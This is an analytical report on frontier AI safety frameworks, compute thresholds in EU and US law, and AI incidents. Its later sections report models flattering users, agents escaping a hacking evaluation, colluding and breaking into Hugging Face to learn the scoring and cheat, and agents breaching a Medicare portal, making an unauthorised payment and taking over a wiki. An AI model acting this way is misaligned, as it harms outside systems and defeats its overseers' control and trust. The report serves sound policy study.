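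The 2026 document also sets a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from a single incident. A disaster that killed 500 people would count under this definition but not under the 2025 one. Each additional risk that qualifies still needs a test and a response before it has much effect on a release.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic track

Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for CBRN, cyberattacks, AI research and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the manipulation threshold as covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

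In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for less extreme risks. So far they cover CBRN threats and the combined area of AI research and misalignment. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Lower levels require more testing but give earlier warning, which is useful if abilities improve faster than expected.

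Google DeepMind chooses its critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require. This should produce a focused list, but an unusual route to disaster may not count as a main one. The company says it is still looking for other areas of risk. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the lower levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

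Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and the second concerns new ones that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The third concerns misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and the fourth concerns AI that could automate or greatly accelerate research. None specifically covers cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or manipulation.

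| Risk | OpenAI (May 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological threats | Tiers | Threshold | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Listed, but absent from the upper tiers | Covered by the CBRN category | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tiers | Threshold | No separate threshold |
| Manipulation | Listed, no tiers | Threshold | No separate threshold |
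| Automated AI research | Tiers | Threshold | Threshold |
| Misaligned AI | Exploratory tiers | Lower threshold | Threshold |

Anthropic says that its policy is not meant to be comprehensive and that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society, and with legal requirements through separate documents. As with the head-injury rules, the danger of leaving something out of a screen depends largely on what happens to the cases it doesn't cover.

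Anthropic also leaves some risks untested, partly because they are harder to measure. Its research threshold covers fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the others and partly because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers forward. The second reason is a good one for testing AI research first, but a model could still become dangerous in weapons development without doing unusually well at AI research.

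Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when it lacks adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unless other developers do too. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. Whether or not that is right, a threshold offers less protection if the company does not have to stop when it lacks the recommended safeguards.

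### Twelve frameworks compared

The broadest comparison comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise decisions about them.

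Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. That suggests much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting one another's best practices, though even those practices combined fall well short of SaferAI's standard.

Nine of the twelve companies covered between two and four areas of risk. Only Google DeepMind covered all four that SaferAI suggested: cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation and AI research. OpenAI still scored higher for its coverage of known risks (63% against 43%) because it divided autonomy into several more specific risks. Most of these narrower risks are research categories with no threshold, so OpenAI received credit for naming risks that it does not have to test for before each release.

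Few companies explained what they left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for this. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for choosing risks, but object that neither explains why the excluded risks fail those criteria. The objection seems fair for persuasion but rather harsh for nuclear threats, since OpenAI gave a full paragraph of reasons for how it treated them.

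Meta's criteria came first, and OpenAI says they partly inspired its own. Meta also scored highest for working out how a disaster might happen. It begins with a catastrophic outcome, such as an AI breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish, then maps the events that could lead to it and the abilities a model would need. This gives outsiders something specific to check, but it only covers outcomes that someone has thought of.

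Cohere excludes nuclear and radiological threats, as well as AI that acts or copies itself autonomously, because, it says, research on how likely these dangers are has been limited in its methods and transparency. Weak research is a reason to be uncertain about a probability, but not to assume it is low. If a harm is severe enough, even a small probability could justify some testing. A developer would still have to weigh the benefit of testing against its cost, and no company in the comparison published the probability or severity scores that outsiders would need to do this themselves.

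The lowest scores were for finding new kinds of risk, where all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might uncover new dangers, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process intended to discover new categories of risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework would presumably have scored higher, since it named the team responsible and required a monthly report.

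These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, for example, but SaferAI gave no credit for practices missing from a framework. A company with a score near zero may therefore still look for new risks. Scores can also overstate what a company does, because companies do not always keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them.

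SaferAI also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could score well with a threshold that was far too high. The scores involve judgement, and other rankings differ. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind (21% against 20%), while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which it ranked third. Some scores are now out of date, including Anthropic's, which is for its May 2025 policy.

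### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and California now influence which risks companies list. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets certain standards. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally.

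The European Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess: cyberattacks, CBRN threats, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also requires signatories to look for others. METR (2025) published a model framework for companies that want to follow the Code. The framework combines the four risks with a structured process for identifying more. Its definition of a systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An AI model that distorted elections could meet this definition without killing anyone.

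California's definition is narrower. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition doesn't list manipulation, and the single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small events, however large the total.

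With a closed list like California's, companies know which risks they have to address, such as cyberattacks, and a regulator can easily check that they have done so. Europe's open-ended duty is better suited to a danger that nobody has thought of yet, but it is harder to enforce because a regulator would struggle to show that a company should have found an unlisted risk.

SB 53 may also discourage companies from listing many risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them, because a developer that promises to test for eight risks has more ways to violate its framework than one that promises to test for the legal minimum.

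OpenAI's 2026 document suggests that the law can lengthen a company's list of risks. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy both sets of rules and restored manipulation, which it had removed the year before. There is less evidence that the European duty to look for other risks had an effect. OpenAI says it has structured processes for identifying systemic risks and consults outside experts where appropriate, yet the four risks it lists are the four named in the Code. It may have searched thoroughly and found no others that qualified, but an outsider cannot tell because the document does not describe any risks that OpenAI considered and rejected.

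## Computing thresholds that decide which AI models are examined

Laws on severe AI risks apply only to some models, because requiring a full risk assessment of every model a student trains would make little sense. Lawmakers therefore need a quick way to pick out the potentially dangerous models. In Europe and several American states, they screen models mainly by how much computation the developer used to train them. Models above the threshold are examined more closely.

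### How to count the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. The model goes through its training data in small pieces called tokens, which may be parts of words or letters of a protein sequence. For each token, the computers carry out about six operations for every parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. Two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to improve it. A common estimate is therefore:

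training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For example, in 2023 researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ operations. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the same figure.

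Outsiders can check such a figure against the hardware. The researchers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips for about 163 days. Each chip can carry out at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so the total cannot have been more than about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Chips don't run at top speed the whole time, and the first estimate implies that these averaged about 18% of their top speed. Both figures are on the same side of every threshold below, so the difference between them doesn't matter here.

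Regulators like training compute because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute. Developers also know early how much they will use, since they have to plan their computing budgets before training starts. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that its model will reach it. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists, and experts may disagree about what the results mean.

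### The thresholds in December 2026

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer convinces the European Commission otherwise. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

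The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and that the Illinois law will follow in 2027. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

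In California and New York, the larger duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies some paperwork, but low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. Few companies with low revenue can afford to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, though one with rich investors might do so before it has a product to sell.

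The table compares xTrimoPGLM-100B with each threshold, including two from a 2023 American executive order that is no longer in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | The protein model's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | 6% of the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | 0.6% of the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Starts 1 January 2027 | 0.6% of the threshold |
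| 2023 order, most models | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 | 0.6% of the threshold |
| 2023 order, mainly biological data | 10²³ | Revoked January 2025 | 6 times the threshold |

The comparison concerns only the model's size. The model's developers are Chinese, so the American order would probably not have applied to them, but an American company training the same model would have had to report it.

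*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a newer model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is closer to the EU threshold, but still only 22% of it.

### Which dangerous models fall below the line

Biology models can be small because they learn about a much narrower subject than a chatbot does, but they can still be harmful. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of models that can design new proteins. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

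They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. There is therefore a good case for examining such models, but no evidence so far that leaving them out has led to an attack.

Distilled models can also fall below the threshold. Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a large one, so that the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities. Suppose a developer has a model with 1 trillion parameters write 1 trillion tokens of text, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on that text. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 1% of the EU threshold. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10²⁴. Even if a regulator counted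 both, the total would be about a fifth of the threshold.

A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, and if the original was above the threshold, its developer should already have looked for dangerous abilities. This is less reassuring if someone else distilled it and removed the safeguards. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, takes even less computation than distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts it at typically less than 1% of the computation used to train the model originally.

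Developers and users can also make a model more capable after training by using more computation each time they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is often easy in hacking because an attack either works or doesn't.

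According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ with enough computation at run time. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. None of the thresholds that *Beyond Training* reviews counts computation at run time. Including it would be difficult because it depends on what each user does with the model after release, so regulators could no longer tell early on whether a model crosses a threshold.

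A fixed threshold also gets less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of the same ability, so the threshold may miss a growing number of dangerous models. As computation gets cheaper, the number of ordinary models above the threshold also grows. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

### A lower threshold for biology

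President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report most AI models to the government only if they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train them. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither California's law nor New York's sets a lower threshold for biology models.

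The provision added one question to the screen, about the kind of data, and would have caused few false alarms at first. Epoch AI studied nearly 100 biology models and named one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that exceeded the threshold. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. A company training a model above the threshold would have had to send the government a report, a fairly light burden compared with not knowing that a dangerous model exists. The burden would have grown, though, because training compute for biology models had been rising eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, successors to those dozen or so models could have exceeded the threshold within about a year.

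Because the biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, Epoch AI points out that a developer could include every known protein sequence in a large language model's training data without meeting it. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens. If the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences average 300 letters each, they would make up about 2 trillion of those tokens, or a fifth. The developer would have spent about 2 × 10²⁴ operations on biological data, 20 times the biological threshold, without having to report anything. Counting only the operations spent on biological data, whatever their share of the total, would have closed this gap.

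Small biology models would still have fallen below the thresholds. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but this is probably a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²¹, far below even the biological threshold. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, if it went through the data two or three times. The smallest version is also the hardest to control, because it is the only one that anybody can download. Users can reach the larger versions only through the company's service, which filters requests for safety.

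### The EU's power to designate smaller models

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new evidence.

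When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Only one of the criteria concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025). The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. Designation is therefore well suited to a small language model that has become dangerous through distillation or clever use at run time.

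It may work less well for biology models, even though the annex lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Its guidelines suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, which seems to mean human language. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines also exclude models built specifically for physical systems, so ESM3 could be ruled out before anyone considers how dangerous it is. As with the CATCH head-injury rule, the entry condition may do more harm than the questions that follow.

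Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, but the matter isn't settled. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in a certain way, should count as general. ESM3 appears to meet that description.

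There appears to be no official record of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. The scientists who can alert it to such models started only in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act but no designation. The panel was still deciding what its first work on biological and other risks should cover. The power to designate models therefore allows the law to cover rare cases, but only if someone notices them. Developers must report a general-purpose model below the threshold only if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a weaker or more specialised model could be dangerous without anyone having to report it.

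### Is a first filter enough?

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve further scrutiny, because it is related to a model's abilities and outsiders can verify it. They accepted that it is an imperfect guide to risk, so a regulator should use it to decide which models to examine, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

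This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms. If a large model is harmless, the closer look should show that, and the developer has lost some time and money. It is a weaker answer to missed cases, because a model below the threshold never gets the closer look. The two-step depression screen had the same problem, because patients who scored too low on the first two questions were never asked the one about suicidal thoughts.

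Newer work has mostly focused on the models that these thresholds miss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. *Beyond Training* describes four ways, first set out by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a highly capable model without crossing the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using extra computation at run time.

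Given these criticisms, a regulator should not treat a model below the threshold as safe, but they are not a reason to abandon the threshold. The largest new models are still an obvious place to look for new dangers, and compute identifies them with little effort. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) has looked into more complicated methods, commissioning six expert reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds and others on ways to categorise models. Tests of ability could catch some small but dangerous models, but would have to be run on many more models than regulators examine now.

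## AI incidents outside the tracked risks

Incidents at AI companies are a partial check on whether developers look for the right dangers in the right places. A developer's screen can miss a danger in three ways:

- Category not tracked: the developer had no test or threshold for that kind of harm.
- Stage of use out of scope: the developer had safeguards but used them mainly for released products, and the harm happened during training or testing.
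- Tested and missed: the developer tested for the harm, but the model passed.

Some incidents fit more than one of these descriptions, so the table gives the main one.

| Incident | Main way the screen missed it |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | Category not tracked |
| ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or emotional reliance, 2025 | Category not tracked |
| ChatGPT users with suicidal thoughts, 2025 | Tested and missed |
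| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Stage of use out of scope |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stage of use out of scope |
| Anthropic models' breaches during evaluations, disclosed in 2026 | Stage of use out of scope |

### The sycophantic update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

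OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for sycophancy before releasing the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, which doesn't describe a lonely person asking for encouragement. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery.

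Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the other results were good, much as a total-score rule lets good results outweigh a worrying one. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests. Its other promise is closer to a hard stop, because it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if OpenAI cannot measure them precisely and the other figures look good.

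Testing each change separately did not reveal the problem either. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had looked beneficial individually but together made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing sycophancy test with OpenAI's promise, in its Preparedness Framework, to build for safety at every step. This is a reasonable criticism of the company, but the framework's tracked categories were unlikely to catch sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with people too readily, and even the persuasion category, which OpenAI dropped that month, was about models that change people's minds.

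### Users in mental distress

OpenAI already had standard tests for how its models respond to suicide and self-harm. But after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations as an area to improve. It has since built a test from difficult long conversations, and estimates that its latest models are more than 95% reliable on it.

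Other kinds of distress had no standard test. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would test all future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. It also estimated the share of users who showed signs of distress in a given week. The last column multiplies those shares by the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. The number of users had probably grown by October, so the true figures may be higher.

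| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per 500 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some people more than once. The numbers also include people who showed signs of distress whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been distressed anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

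Such conversations are easy to miss in a general test. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would have a 37% chance of including none. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong.

OpenAI acknowledges that the rates are uncertain. If a detector found 90% of the 350,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag 315,000 people correctly and about 500,000 wrongly. The apparent rate would then be 0.16% instead of 0.07%. The clinicians who graded the model's answers also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

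The new tests revealed a weakness in a model that OpenAI had already released. In an addendum to GPT-5's safety report, OpenAI gave the August version 87% for handling suicidal intent, but only 51% for emotional reliance and 27% for other mental health problems. By October, the score for emotional reliance had risen to 98% and the score for other mental health problems to 93%. The tests are deliberately difficult, so the August scores do not mean that most real answers were bad. But they show that a model can score well on suicide without also scoring well on psychosis.

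OpenAI's standard tests now include emotional reliance, but it is not a tracked category with its own threshold. OpenAI gives more than 50 deaths from a single incident as an example of severe harm, whereas harm from emotional reliance is spread over many separate conversations. As a purely hypothetical example, if bad answers led to one death for every 10,000 of the 750,000 users with signs of suicidal planning, 75 people would die, which is more than 50, but each death would be a separate incident.

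### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each model ran as many separate agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

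OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected its agents to it.

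### Was the gap in the list or in the rules?

OpenAI already tracked cyberattacks as a risk, so a missing category doesn't fully explain the break-in. The larger problem was that the safeguards applied at release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes the Preparedness Framework as the document OpenAI used to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. But the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), so a pre-release check would not have covered it.

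OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Reducing safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. When the company later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had not been running its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning on these evaluations.

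OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already studied the attack and improved its monitoring when it made it. METR did not check OpenAI's account. Its investigators spent six days at the company, looked mainly at one week of activity, and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records.

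A High cybersecurity rating is supposed to trigger protections against misaligned models when OpenAI uses them heavily inside the company. But Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI argued these protections were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods. The list of risks included that ability, long-range autonomy, only as a research category, so an important safeguard depended on an ability OpenAI did not have to test for before each release.

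Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the experts. But he noted that the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough.

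The thresholds also describe what one model can do, whereas hundreds of agents carried out this attack together. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. An accurate test of a single agent could therefore still underestimate the danger.

Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic's has no separate one, yet both companies' models broke out of tests. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but this suggests that listing cyberattacks as a risk makes little difference if the safeguards do not cover testing.

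### The Medicare breach and the 19 published cases

Internal work other than hacking tests can also go wrong. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

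OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following day. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported it.

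By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, and that months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. In one case, a model made an unauthorised payment with someone else's cryptocurrency during a test. In another, which OpenAI marked as critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

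Many of the 19 cases came from training or testing, so they fit the same pattern as the Medicare breach. The hospital case was also partly tested, but the automated grader checking the model's work marked some of the improper answers as correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns that when cheating goes undetected in training, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to cheat again.

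These incidents may reveal as much about ordinary security as about safety frameworks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented some of them. OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient controls, but also that its models had improved faster than it expected.

### A warning from a tracked category

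OpenAI's tracked categories sometimes give warning of danger, as they did with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluations.

The existing threshold probably helped the company act quickly, because staff had a definition of a dangerous result and a planned response. OpenAI had neither for sycophancy, so it had to decide whether a few testers' doubts should hold up a release.

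Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI assessed Astra only weeks afterward, when the company had good reason to be cautious. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have reached the same conclusion in June, or whether the warning prevented any harm.

### Why the incidents do not add up to a rate

To calculate a rate of misbehaviour, researchers would need to know how many times models could have misbehaved. OpenAI says the review that found the Medicare breach covered billions of runs. Dividing 19 cases by one billion gives about 1 in 50 million. But in the hacking evaluation, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 1,200 joined the unauthorised exchange of messages, a rate of more than 1%. Neither figure measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

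OpenAI's cases also differ in how many events they cover. One covers 27 separate summaries in which a model wrote improper instructions to itself, and another covers two occasions, in October and January. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to that October, while Forlini dates the earliest of the 19 to January.

Public databases can also count the same event more than once. The OECD's AI incident monitor has at least three entries that include the Hugging Face break-in: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026).

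OpenAI did not disclose that its agents also took over a German wiki about programming, where they made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company chose not to because the incident resembled others it had already shared. Outside researchers published the evidence instead, and Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers later found more websites that the agents appeared to have used.

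The law does not necessarily require disclosure of these incidents. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover them. The European code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident does not clearly fit either description, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI now has a voluntary process that lets any employee flag a case. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days, but complicated ones that involve other organisations can take much longer.

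Developers that disclose more incidents can look worse in lists built from public sources. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents, 21 from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each developer publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more often than OpenAI's, or that developers missing from the list have safer models. The OpenAI cases cluster in May and June, but those may be the months the company searched most thoroughly, so the cluster doesn't prove that misbehaviour peaked then.

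The incidents are also little evidence of how well frameworks prevent catastrophes. The known agent incidents did far less damage than what OpenAI and California count as severe harm. OpenAI's figures do not measure how many people chatbots have harmed by mishandling mental distress, so that number is unknown.

### Rightly narrow, or showing their gaps?

On one reading of these incidents, frameworks are rightly narrow because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a company can deal with smaller harms in other ways. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy problem within days and could reverse the update, but it could not reverse a biological attack. Adding every embarrassing failure to a framework would take time away from preventing irreversible harm.

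Wider coverage also costs money. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers. Monitoring every minor experiment this way would leave the company with less computation for other safety research. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack.

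The other reading is that small incidents expose gaps that could allow a much larger one. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Its agents stole limited data, but a more capable model with the same freedom might do far more damage. The company also could not have reversed the break-in by withdrawing a product, as it did with the sycophantic update.

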